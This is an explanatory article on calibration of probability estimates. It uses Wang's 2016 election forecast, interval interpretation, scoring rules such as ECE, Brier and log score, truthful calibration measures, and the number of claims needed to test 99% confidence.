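# Calibration of probability estimates and the meaning of a 99% confidence claim

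## What a 99% confidence claim asserts

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities people state and how often the things they describe happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gave a 30% chance of rain, and if about 99 of every 100 statements she makes with 99% confidence are true. The idea comes from weather forecasting and probability theory. Psychologists have since used it to measure overconfidence, and computer scientists use it to judge whether a language model's confidence matches its accuracy. Near certainty, a small difference in accuracy can multiply the error rate. Someone who claims 99% confidence but is right 95% of the time makes five times as many mistakes as a calibrated person would at that confidence.

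Sam Wang, a Princeton professor of molecular biology, ran a poll-based forecasting site that had for some time put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election at 98–99%. Two days before the election on 8 November, he explained why. Clinton lost. A 99% claim allows for a loss, so the result alone does not show that the estimate was too high. The way Wang reached the estimate is better evidence against it.

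Wang explained the method in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (2016). The method reduced the state polls to one figure, the distance they would all have to move together to produce a tie, which was 2.6 percentage points in Clinton's favour. The win probability was the chance that the polls were not jointly wrong by more than this, and it depended on a single parameter, the likely size of an error shared across the states. Wang called estimating it "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly". The error followed a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-like curve with fat tails. A typical error of half a point gives Clinton 99%, one of 1.1 points gives 95%, and one of four points, roughly what the rival site FiveThirtyEight assumed, gives about 72%.

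By election day, Wang had adopted the 1.1-point figure, the lead had slipped to 2.2 points, and *Final Projections 2016* gave a last forecast of 93%. In a post-mortem for the Princeton Election Consortium (2016), Wang wrote that his original estimate of the shared error had been too low and that it had seemed a minor parameter when he set up the model. He had found an average error of 0.6 points over six presidential elections, which are too few to show how often an error of 2.6 points occurs. Three days before election day, Nate Silver, FiveThirtyEight's founder, had objected that 98% or 99% was "not defensible based on the empirical evidence", in a message that Progress Pond (2016) reproduced.

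### Belief, odds and hit rates

Probability in this sense is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly someone expects something to be true, given what they know. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, interprets weather forecasters' percentages this way. Such a number is better understood as an estimate of the event itself, which will be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Dawid adds that it is rarely an estimate of some "objective" probability. So we can ask whether 99% was reasonable without assuming that Clinton had a true chance of winning that Wang misjudged.

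A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Some differences are easier to see in odds than in percentages. A 91% probability means odds of only about 10 to 1, and it gives the underdog nine times the chance that 99% does. Wang nevertheless told readers that the race was basically settled at either figure, which may have been good advice for a volunteer choosing where to spend the last weekend of a campaign.

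The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so the step from 90% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 90%. The scale is useful because the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up on it. To move from even odds to 99%, a person needs evidence that is 99 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so no finite amount of evidence is enough to reach 100%.

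Someone who says "99%" may be reporting a belief, offering odds, or promising a hit rate (the share of a set of claims that turn out true). In practice, these three do not always match.

Read as a report of belief, a 99% confidence claim describes how confident the speaker is. It is false if she is insincere or mistaken about her own confidence. An accurate report can still be a poor guide to what is true, because people sometimes sincerely hold strong beliefs on weak grounds.

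On the betting interpretation, a 99% confidence claim describes which bets you would regard as fair. In the definition that Dawid uses, your probability for an event A is π if you would regard as fair a bet that pays you c(A − π), where A is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If π = 0.99 and c = $100, you gain $1 if the event happens and lose $99 if it doesn't. The stake c can also be negative, so you must be equally willing to take the other side, paying $1 if the event happens and collecting $99 if it doesn't. Someone who would take only the first bet thinks the event is more likely than 99%, and someone who would take only the second thinks it is less likely. Inconsistent probabilities can lead to a guaranteed loss. A person who gives 99% to an event and 5% to its failure will regard as fair a pair of bets with $100 stakes that together lose $4 whatever happens. Theorists call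 avoiding every such loss coherence, and it amounts to obeying the laws of probability.

Real wagers are a rougher guide. *U. professor eats bug on live television* (The Daily Princetonian, 2016) reports that Wang had promised to eat a bug if Donald Trump won more than 240 electoral votes, and ate one on CNN. The promise set a public penalty for being wrong, but Wang stood to win nothing if he was right, so it implied no particular odds. Even when both sides stake money, people dislike large losses, which is why Dawid asks for small stakes.

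On the hit-rate reading, a 99% confidence claim means that about one in a hundred of all the statements I make with that much confidence will be false. This is the only one of the three readings that can be checked directly against outcomes. It is also the most demanding. A claim of 99.99% confidence would seem to require ten thousand equally safe statements with only one error among them, and whether such a claim really implies this is disputed. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1983) tried to bring the readings together by arguing that obeying the laws of probability when expressing opinions is equivalent to meeting a basic standard stated in terms of frequencies. But this equivalence concerns whether a person's opinions are consistent with one another, and someone with consistent opinions can still be wrong far more often than they expect, for example by believing statements at 99%, betting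 on them at 99 to 1, and being right 85% of the time.

### What one outcome can show

In August 2026, the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts on future events, gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin. David Crowley won by less than half a percentage point. Luana Lopes Lara, one of Kalshi's founders, replied that "5% is not 0%" (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). The reply is correct, but it would have been just as correct at a price of 60% or 99%, so it doesn't show that 95% was accurate. Grigera Naón also lists two other upsets from the preceding months, both at prices of about 75%. These don't show that the markets are poorly calibrated either, because anyone who looks for upsets will find some. Calculating a hit rate requires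 all the contracts that traded near 95%, including the many that nobody wrote about because the favourite won.

A single result is still some evidence. Clinton's defeat was 30 to 40 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast of a 60–70% chance of victory as under a forecast of 99%, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should then have trusted FiveThirtyEight much more. A Clinton victory would have told the reader very little, because it was only about one and a half times as probable under the higher forecast. The defeat could not show which probability was right, since it was compatible with both 65% and 93%.

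A single failure refutes a claim of 100% confidence, but not a claim of 99%. Someone who gives an event probability 1 regards a bet on it as fair even though she can never win anything and might lose her whole stake. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the requirement that nothing possible should have probability zero, which implies that only logical certainties should have probability one. Dawid notes an exception for idealised cases with infinitely many outcomes. For example, a dart has zero probability of landing on any exactly specified point of the board, yet it lands somewhere. The rule still applies to elections, diagnoses and answers to quiz questions.

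### Calibration and informative forecasts

Dawid defines calibration over a long, in principle infinite, sequence of forecasts. A forecaster's calibration curve groups days with similar forecast probabilities of rain, say those near 30%, and plots the proportion of days in each group on which it rained against the stated probability. If the curve lies along the diagonal, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The same test applies to credible intervals, which are ranges given a stated probability of containing the true value. For example, a forecaster might give a 75% probability that tomorrow's high in Denver will fall between 63 and 67 degrees. Such 75% intervals are calibrated if 75% of them contain the measured high.

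Dawid points out that forecasts can pass this test without being good. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every day. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. They lack resolution, the ability to separate the days when it rains from the days when it does not. Forecasts made with high confidence can have the same flaw. In a desert town where it rains on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who says every evening, with 99% confidence, that tomorrow will be dry is perfectly calibrated but never warns of rain.

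A good overall hit rate can also hide differences in reliability among the claims. A thousand statements made at 99% confidence might consist of 900 simple sums and 100 guesses about history. If all the sums and 90 of the guesses are right, the overall hit rate is exactly 99%, but the guesses are right only 90% of the time, so someone who knew which statements were guesses would give them less than 99%.

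### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

Statisticians also use "99% confidence" in a technical sense that is easy to confuse with a 99% probability. A 99% confidence interval is a range computed from data by a procedure that, over endlessly repeated samples, would produce ranges containing the true value 99% of the time. The 99% describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular range contains the true value, because the school of statistics behind these intervals treats the true value as fixed but unknown and assigns it no probability. Jerzy Neyman, who developed the method in the 1930s, wrote in 1937 that the answer to whether a particular computed range had a 95% probability of containing the true value was "obviously in the negative", in a passage quoted in Science News' *Scientists’ grasp of confidence intervals doesn’t inspire confidence*.

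A procedure can capture the true value 99% of the time without justifying 99% confidence in a particular range it reports. For example, a procedure could ignore the data and report the range "all numbers" 99 times in 100 and an empty range the other time. It would be valid because it captures the true value 99% of the time. But nobody who has seen its output should be 99% confident in it, since the range is either certain to contain the value or certain not to. In a blog discussion titled *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals*, the statistician Andrew Gelman used intervals of this kind to argue that "we can be 95% confident" is wrong as a general translation of a confidence interval. He allowed that the phrase is harmless in many simple problems. With particular starting assumptions, a confidence interval and a credible interval can have the same endpoints.

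In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues tested how well researchers and students know the definition. They told 120 psychology researchers, 34 master's students and 442 first-year students about a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, and asked them to mark six statements about it true or false. All six were false by the textbook definition. The researchers accepted 3.45 of them on average, and the first-years, who had not yet taken a course in statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Among the researchers, 59% agreed that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, and 86% agreed that the hypothesis of a zero mean was likely to be wrong. Only three researchers rejected all six statements.

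How much this proves is debatable. A person ticking boxes at random would accept three of the six statements on average, and because the questionnaire had no correct statement and no "don't know" box, its results can't be used to separate settled misreadings from guesses. In the discussion on Gelman's blog, one reader defended another of the six statements, which expressed 95% confidence that the reported range held the true mean, as correct textbook usage. Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich published an objection that respondents may have had correct readings of their own in mind, and *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals Response to Miller and Ulrich* (2016) is the survey team's reply. None of these objections suggests that the researchers understood the definition well. If they had, their answers should have differed from those of untaught first-years.

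People also shift from one sense to the other outside questionnaires. In June 1988 the NASA climatologist James Hansen told the U.S. Senate (1988) that the probability of a chance warming as large as the one observed was about 1 percent. "So, with 99 percent confidence we can state", he continued, that the warming was a real trend. The 1 percent is the probability of the data if only chance is at work. The 99 percent sounds like the probability that chance is not the explanation, but getting from one to the other requires a starting probability for the trend. If a real trend would be sure to produce such a warming, someone who began at even odds ends at 99%, and someone who began with only a 10% belief in the trend ends at about 92%. According to the newspaper report that the Associated Press (2018) republished for the anniversary, Hansen saw only a 1 percent chance that he was wrong to blame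 rising temperatures on human activity, which is a claim about the cause as well as the trend. Thirty years after the testimony, RealClimate (2018) judged that Hansen had been right to say greenhouse warming was already detectable, but this single claim would have been just as correct if he had made it with 90% confidence.

### Overprecision

"Overconfidence" also has several meanings. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sort the research into three kinds, using examples from a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five answers right when he got three has overestimated his performance. One who thinks she came top when half the class beat her has ranked herself too high, which they call overplacement. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, and twenty of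 them scored above five, the group is overprecise, even though those twenty underestimated their scores.

Overprecision, or too much certainty in one's beliefs, is the error that matters for a 99% claim, but the usual way of studying confidence does not isolate it. Researchers ask people a question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then ask how sure they are of the answer. Someone who is too sure of "liqueur" is both too certain and overestimating their performance on that question. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for a range, such as a 90% range for the length of the Nile, and counting how many people's ranges contain the true length. Moore and Healy cite studies in which fewer than half did. These ranges are credible intervals, because they describe a person's belief about one quantity, though psychologists often call them "confidence intervals".

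Wang's forecast went wrong in the same way. His Princeton site and FiveThirtyEight had Clinton ahead by very similar margins, but the Princeton forecast allowed for a polling error of less than one percentage point, while FiveThirtyEight's allowed for about four.

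## How calibration is measured

To measure calibration, you need a list of forecasts and a record of what happened. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 claims about unrelated matters. She gives 50 of them a probability of 99%, and 45 turn out to be true. She gives the other 50 a probability of 60%, and 30 turn out to be true. Her hit rate is 90% for the 99% claims and 60% for the 60% claims.

Her calibration curve, which plots these hit rates against the stated probabilities, has two points. The 60% claims lie on the diagonal, and the 99% claims lie nine percentage points below it. Forecasters often add a bar chart showing how many claims each point represents, because a hit rate from only three claims is unreliable.

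Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to a single number. It is the average absolute gap between stated probability and hit rate, with each group weighted by its share of the claims. The formula is ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |pₖ − hₖ|, where nₖ of the N claims have stated probability pₖ and hit rate hₖ. In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.045. A perfectly calibrated record has an ECE of zero. ECE is probably the most popular measure of calibration error, according to a survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*.

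ECE is poorly suited to claims near certainty. For groups of equal size, a nine-point gap adds the same amount to ECE at 99% as at 60%, even though it means 10 errors per 100 claims instead of 1 at 99%, and 49 instead of 40 at 60%. ECE also gives little weight to small groups. If the forecaster had made 5,000 well-calibrated claims at 60% alongside her 50 claims at 99%, her ECE would have been below 0.001.

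### Choosing the bins

Real forecasts often take many different values, such as 98.7% and 99.2%, with only one claim at each, so people group nearby forecasts into bins before counting. The choice of bins affects the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew calibration curves for three months of daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different curves from 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The ten-bin curve had a sharp spike near 25%, which they attributed to bins with too few forecasts.

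Wide bins can hide errors near 99%. Suppose the forecaster makes another 50 claims at 91%, and all of them are true. She is nine points too confident at 99% and nine points too cautious at 91%, and the ECE of all 150 claims is 0.06. With ten equal-width bins, the 91% and 99% claims share the top bin. Their average stated probability is 95%, and 95 of the 100 are true, so the binned ECE is zero.

Researchers who test machine-learning models have often used 15 bins of equal width. The top bin runs from about 93% to 100%, so it mixes claims at 94% with claims at 99.9%. Calibrated claims at 94% are wrong 60 times as often as those at 99.9%. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that 15 bins understated the calibration error for some combinations of model and dataset. Some people plot each point at the midpoint of its bin instead of at the average forecast. With ten bins,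 the top bin's midpoint is 95%, so claims made at 99% would look perfectly calibrated if only 95% of them were true.

Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If the forecaster had varied her original 100 forecasts in the sixth decimal place so that no two were equal, each would form its own group with a hit rate of 0% or 100%, and her ECE would rise from 0.045 to about 0.294. Gopalan and Hu give a more extreme example with two equally common kinds of case, where the event always happens in the first kind and never in the second. A forecaster who gives 50% to both is perfectly calibrated. If she moves to just above 50% for the first kind and just below 50% for the second, her ECE rises from zero to almost 0.5, even though her forecasts have become slightly more informative. The error disappears with an odd number of bins, because both forecasts fall in the middle bin, but returns with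 an even number, because a boundary at 50% separates them.

A larger sample allows more bins, but the gain is slow. Futami and Fujisawa, in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), found that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of forecasts, and that the error in the estimate shrinks at the same rate. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many forecasts. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) also found in experiments that the best number of bins grows with the sample. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the estimate of binned ECE has a built-in bias, which becomes negligible only if there are few bins compared with forecasts. Even then, binned ECE is a weaker test than ECE, because errors within a bin can still cancel.

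Two alternatives avoid fixed bins. *V-ECE* (2026) fits the calibration curve with a classification algorithm. For ordinary ECE, the fitted curve only has to be on the correct side of the diagonal at each forecast, which is easier than getting its height right. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and their colleagues instead assume that the hit rate never falls as the stated probability rises. Their algorithm merges neighbouring groups of forecasts whenever the higher forecasts have the lower hit rate, so two people with the same data always get the same curve. But the assumption can also hide errors. In the example with 150 claims, the 91% claims have a higher hit rate than the 99% claims, so the algorithm merges them and assigns 95% to both. The forecaster then appears to be four points too confident at 99% instead of nine. Counting her 99% claims separately is a better way to judge whether to trust them.

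### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For a 99% claim, the squared difference is 0.0001 if the claim is true and 0.9801 if it is false. For a 60% claim, the values are 0.16 and 0.36. The squared differences for the original 100 claims add up to 16.905, so their Brier score is 0.16905.

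The perfectly calibrated 60% claims account for 12 of those 16.905 points. They cost so much because claims that are true 60% of the time are hard to predict, so the Brier score alone is not a measure of calibration. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

- Uncertainty is h(1 − h), where h is the overall hit rate. Here 75 of the 100 claims are true, so it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. This is the score the forecaster would have got by saying 75% every time.
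- Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's hit rate and the overall hit rate. The groups' hit rates of 90% and 60% are both 15 points from 75%, so it is 0.15² = 0.0225.
- Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and hit rate, which is 0.5 × 0.09² = 0.00405. The name is confusing, because a lower value is better.

The three parts combine to give the original score: 0.1875 − 0.0225 + 0.00405 = 0.16905. Separating safer claims from riskier ones improved the forecaster's score by 0.0225, while overconfidence worsened it by only 0.00405, even though her 99% claims were wrong ten times as often as she expected.

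Murphy's split is exact only if the forecasts take a limited number of distinct values. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a more general version, which also works with scores other than the Brier score. It replaces each forecast with its recalibrated value and measures how much the score improves. Changing the forecaster's 99% claims to 90% lowers her Brier score to 0.165, an improvement of 0.00405, as before.

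The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose you believe a claim with probability p but report r. Your expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Only the last term depends on your report, and it is smallest when r = p. This result depends on squaring the difference between forecast and outcome. If the penalty were the plain difference, someone with a 90% belief would expect to lose 0.18 by reporting 90% and only 0.10 by reporting 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) warns against linear scores for this reason, despite their intuitive appeal. Counting right and wrong answers is proper in a weaker sense. Forecasters have no reason to misreport their beliefs, but a 60% claim and a 99% claim get the same score.

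Published scores use different scales. Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better and add the squared differences for both possible outcomes, so their Brier score for a yes-or-no claim has the opposite sign and twice the magnitude. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats lower scores as better.

### The log score and extreme claims

The log score is also proper. For a claim with stated probability p, the penalty is −ln(p) if the claim is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. The penalty for a 99% claim is therefore about 0.01 if it is true and 4.6 if it is false. The forecaster averages 0.470 on her 99% claims and 0.673 on her 60% claims, for an overall log score of 0.571.

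If she had said 75% every time, her Brier score would have been worse (0.1875 instead of 0.169), but her log score would have been slightly better (0.562 instead of 0.571). By the log score, her overconfidence at 99% more than cancelled out the benefit of telling the two groups apart. With calibrated forecasts of 90% and 60%, her log score would have been 0.499.

The table shows the average extra penalty for stating various probabilities when 90% of the claims are true.

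| Stated probability | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.0081 | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.0098 | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.00998 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.01 | infinite |

The log score penalizes the same exaggeration more heavily near 100% than near 50%, while the Brier score penalizes both equally. Saying 59% when the true rate is 50% adds an average of 0.0081 to the Brier penalty, as does saying 99% when the true rate is 90%. On the log score, the exaggeration from 50% to 59% adds only about 0.016, roughly a ninth as much as the one from 90% to 99%. If the true rate is 90%, moving from 99% to 99.99% adds little to the Brier penalty but makes the extra log penalty about four times as large. A single false claim at 100% makes the total log penalty infinite, however accurate the other claims are.

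Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference with a result by the statistician Mark Schervish. Suppose many people will each act only if the probability of success reaches their own threshold. A climber might cross a snow bridge only if it is at least 95% likely to hold. A forecast of 99% for a bridge with a 90% chance of holding misleads everyone whose threshold is between 90% and 99%. A proper score adds up the resulting losses over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold q in proportion to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 25 times as large at 99% as at 50%.

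The log score is the better choice when people will rely on the difference between 99% and 99.9%, but a handful of errors can determine the result. The forecaster's five false claims at 99% account for 40% of her total log penalty, and a single false claim at 99.99% would add 9.2, about as much as two false claims at 99%. A long record is therefore even more important when the claims are extreme.

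### Scoring intervals

The simplest test of interval estimates is their coverage, the share that contain the true value. But coverage is a bad basis for a reward, because uninformative intervals can achieve it perfectly. Someone asked for ten 90% intervals can answer nine questions with "between minus infinity and infinity" and the tenth with an absurd range, such as one to two million for the population of the United Kingdom. The first nine are certain to contain the true value and the tenth is certain to miss it, so the coverage is exactly 90%.

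The interval score, or Winkler score, prevents this by penalizing width as well as misses. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Robert Winkler in 1972. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, the penalty is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval. An unbounded interval therefore has an infinite penalty. If a forecast puts tomorrow's high in Denver between 63 and 67 degrees and the high is 65, the penalty is 4. If the high is 70, the penalty is 4 + 8 × 3 = 28 if the range was given as a 75% interval, and 4 + 200 × 3 = 604 if it was given as a 99% interval.

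The factor of 2/α means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the interval they believe. Raising the upper end of a 99% interval by one degree always adds one point for width, but it removes up to 200 points if the true value lies above the original end. The change lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a value beyond that end is more than 1 in 200. The same applies at the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 0.5% chance on each side.

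Gneiting and Raftery also used a simulation to show that large differences in quality may not show up in coverage. They generated a long series of numbers in which some values were much harder to predict than others. They then compared three methods of giving 95% intervals for the next value, with 100,000 intervals each. The scores in the table have the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
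|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the interval to the current uncertainty | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Always give the same interval | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Minimise the average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

All three methods have almost perfect coverage. The last produces the narrowest intervals on average, but it does so by shrinking the interval to a single point when the next value is hardest to predict, which would mislead anyone relying on the interval to judge uncertainty.

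### Smooth calibration and distance from calibration

Theorists have looked for measures that, unlike ECE, do not jump when forecasts change slightly. In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues proposed measuring how far the forecasts are from the nearest perfectly calibrated set. The forecaster with 100 claims would be perfectly calibrated if she changed her 99% claims to 90%. This would change her forecasts by an average of 0.045, so her distance from calibration is at most 0.045. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), which is mainly about how hard it is to find the distance exactly, points out that changing the forecasts by some average amount changes the distance by no more than that amount.

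Smooth calibration error is easier to calculate. Each forecast p gets a weight w(p) between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts can differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do. The smooth calibration error is the largest average of w(p) × (outcome − p) over all the claims that any such weights can produce. ECE is the same calculation without the limit on how much the weights can differ, so the weight can flip from −1 to 1 between two almost identical forecasts. The forecaster's smooth calibration error is 0.045, and it barely changes if she varies her forecasts in the sixth decimal place.

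*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler proof that smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of the "lower" distance to calibration, the smallest distance consistent with the forecasts and outcomes. This may be less than the true distance, which also depends on other differences between the cases.

But smooth calibration is a poor test of 99% claims because it barely distinguishes them from 91% claims, which should be wrong nine times as often. In the example with 150 claims, the weights at 91% and 99% can differ by at most 0.08, so the two nine-point errors almost cancel. The smooth calibration error is only 0.0024, while the ECE is 0.06. Such a small penalty makes sense around 50%, where a few points rarely matter.

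Calibration can also matter for decisions. If you know nothing about a case except a perfectly calibrated forecast, you can do no better than to act as if the forecast were correct. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who would rather carry an umbrella unnecessarily nine times than be caught in the rain once. That person should take the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 10%. Jessica Hullman, writing on Andrew Gelman's blog, objects that experts usually have information beyond the forecast. A doctor who has just examined a patient, for example, may have good reason to depart from a calibrated prediction.

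A small smooth calibration error does not give even this limited guarantee. If forecasts are always just above 50% when the event won't happen and just below 50% when it will, the smooth calibration error is tiny, but anyone who acts on forecasts above 50% will be wrong every time. Earlier work showed that adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them limits the harm, and Gopalan and colleagues extend that guarantee. One suitable amount of noise is the square root of the smooth calibration error. For the forecaster with 100 claims, this is about 21 percentage points in either direction, which would hide the difference between 90% and 99%.

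### Measures that reward misreporting

Someone who wants a low ECE can often get one by stating probabilities she doesn't believe. If the forecaster had guessed that about three quarters of her 100 claims were true, she could have said 75% for each one. Her ECE would have been zero, but her forecasts would have had no resolution.

If she has made five errors in 50 claims at 99%, she could also repair her record by adding 450 claims that are certain to be true, such as simple sums, and giving each of them 99%. She would then have 495 true claims out of 500, which is exactly 99%. The Brier score gives her no reason to understate her confidence in the sums, since she would score slightly better by giving them 100%.

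*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) began the systematic study of this problem. They call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest or nearly lowest expected penalty. Proper scores have this property, but they do not isolate calibration. A forecaster who correctly gives 60% to claims that are true 60% of the time will average a Brier score of 0.24 however many forecasts she makes. A calibration measure should approach zero for her and stay well above zero for a miscalibrated forecaster.

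Haghtalab and colleagues found that forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast can score much better on existing calibration measures by misstating their beliefs. In one of their examples, a coin toss is followed by an event that cannot happen and then by one that is certain, and the sequence repeats. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. The coin will rarely land heads exactly half the time, so her record will usually look slightly miscalibrated. A dishonest forecaster can offset each toss immediately. After heads, she gives 50% to the impossible event, and after tails, she gives 50% to the certain one, so exactly half of her 50% forecasts come true. Haghtalab and colleagues reduced the benefit of this strategy by calculating smooth calibration error on a random selection of the forecasts, so that the forecaster cannot know which errors will count. An honest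 forecaster's expected error is then at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve.

A perfectly truthful measure exists if all the forecasts are made before any outcome is known. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that, under every calibration measure then known, replacing all the forecasts with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. The paper's own measure uses a threshold between 0 and 1 to split the forecasts into two groups, those below it and those at or above it. It sums the differences between forecasts and outcomes in each group, adds the squares of the two sums, and divides by the square of the number of forecasts. The error is the average of this value over all thresholds. For the forecaster with 100 claims, every threshold gives 4.5²/100², or about 0.0020.

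Honesty is the best strategy here because the calculation does not divide by the number of forecasts on each side. When outcomes are independent, luck adds the same expected amount however the forecaster groups her claims, so she gains nothing by merging them. This amount is not negligible in a short record. If the forecaster had correctly said 90% and 60%, luck alone would have given her an average of 0.00165, not far below the 0.0020 she got by saying 99%. The measure is also not very sensitive to errors near certainty, because only 8% of thresholds fall between 91% and 99%.

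*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when forecasters learn the outcomes as they go, no measure can be perfectly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters. Suppose 50 coin tosses are followed by 50 certain events, and all 50 tosses come up tails. An honest forecaster now has 50 forecasts of 50% for heads that all failed, and she should say 100% from then on. If she keeps saying 50% instead, she will end with 50 successes in 100 forecasts and look perfectly calibrated. The chance of 50 tails in a row is less than one in a thousand trillion, so she would almost never have this opportunity. Gokul and colleagues also constructed measures for which the possible gain from dishonesty shrinks almost exponentially as the record grows.

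## How many claims it takes to test 99%

The forecaster in the last section missed 5 of 50 claims, which was enough to show that she was overconfident at 99%. If each claim had had a 99% chance of being true, she would have had about one chance in 7,000 of missing five or more. Smaller shortfalls in accuracy take far more claims to detect. If n claims are independent and each has a probability q of being false, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k misses is C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k claims out of n.

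If 100 independent claims each have a 99% chance of being right, the probability of no misses is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The probability of one miss is also 37%, of two misses 18%, and of three or more 8%. A test that allows at most two misses would pass 92% of forecasters whose true hit rate is 99%, but also 42% of those whose true rate is 97% and 12% of those whose true rate is 95%. Even one miss, which matches a 99% hit rate exactly, is only two and a half times as probable at a true rate of 99% as at 97%.

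Bank regulators test 99% claims every year. Many banks use a model to estimate a daily loss that they should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors count the misses, or days when the bank loses more than the estimate, over 250 trading days. An accurate model should average 2.5 misses. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, gives the error rates for each possible cutoff, assuming that the days are independent. Rejecting models with five or more misses would reject 10.8% of accurate models, but would still accept 12.8% of models whose estimates hold on only 97% of days and 43.9% of those whose estimates hold on 98%. Raising the cutoff to seven misses would reject only 1.4% of accurate models but accept 37.5% of the 97% models.

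The Committee concluded that no single cutoff keeps both kinds of error low, so it uses three zones. Up to four misses carry no penalty, five to nine raise the amount of capital the bank must hold, and with ten or more the supervisor may forbid the model. An accurate model has about three chances in 10,000 of reaching ten misses. Distinguishing a 99% forecaster from a 98% one, with a 5% risk of each kind of error, would take around 1,600 independent claims.

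### The rule of three

Supporting a high hit rate takes the fewest claims when none of them is a miss. If the true miss rate is q, the probability of n claims without a miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. This result, known as the rule of three, means that n claims without a miss rule out, at the 5% level, any miss rate above about 3/n.

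Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 keyhole operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out a risk above 3%, but the risk could still be 2%.

For a miss rate of 1%, the rule gives 300 claims. The exact answer is 299, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 5% and 0.99²⁹⁹ just below it. Each additional nine in the confidence level multiplies the number of claims by about ten, and a single miss raises it by more than half. The outcomes also have to be checked. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that careful checking took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI.

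| To rule out a hit rate below | Claims if none is false | Claims if one is false | Checking time if none is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 65 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 649 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 6,491 hours |

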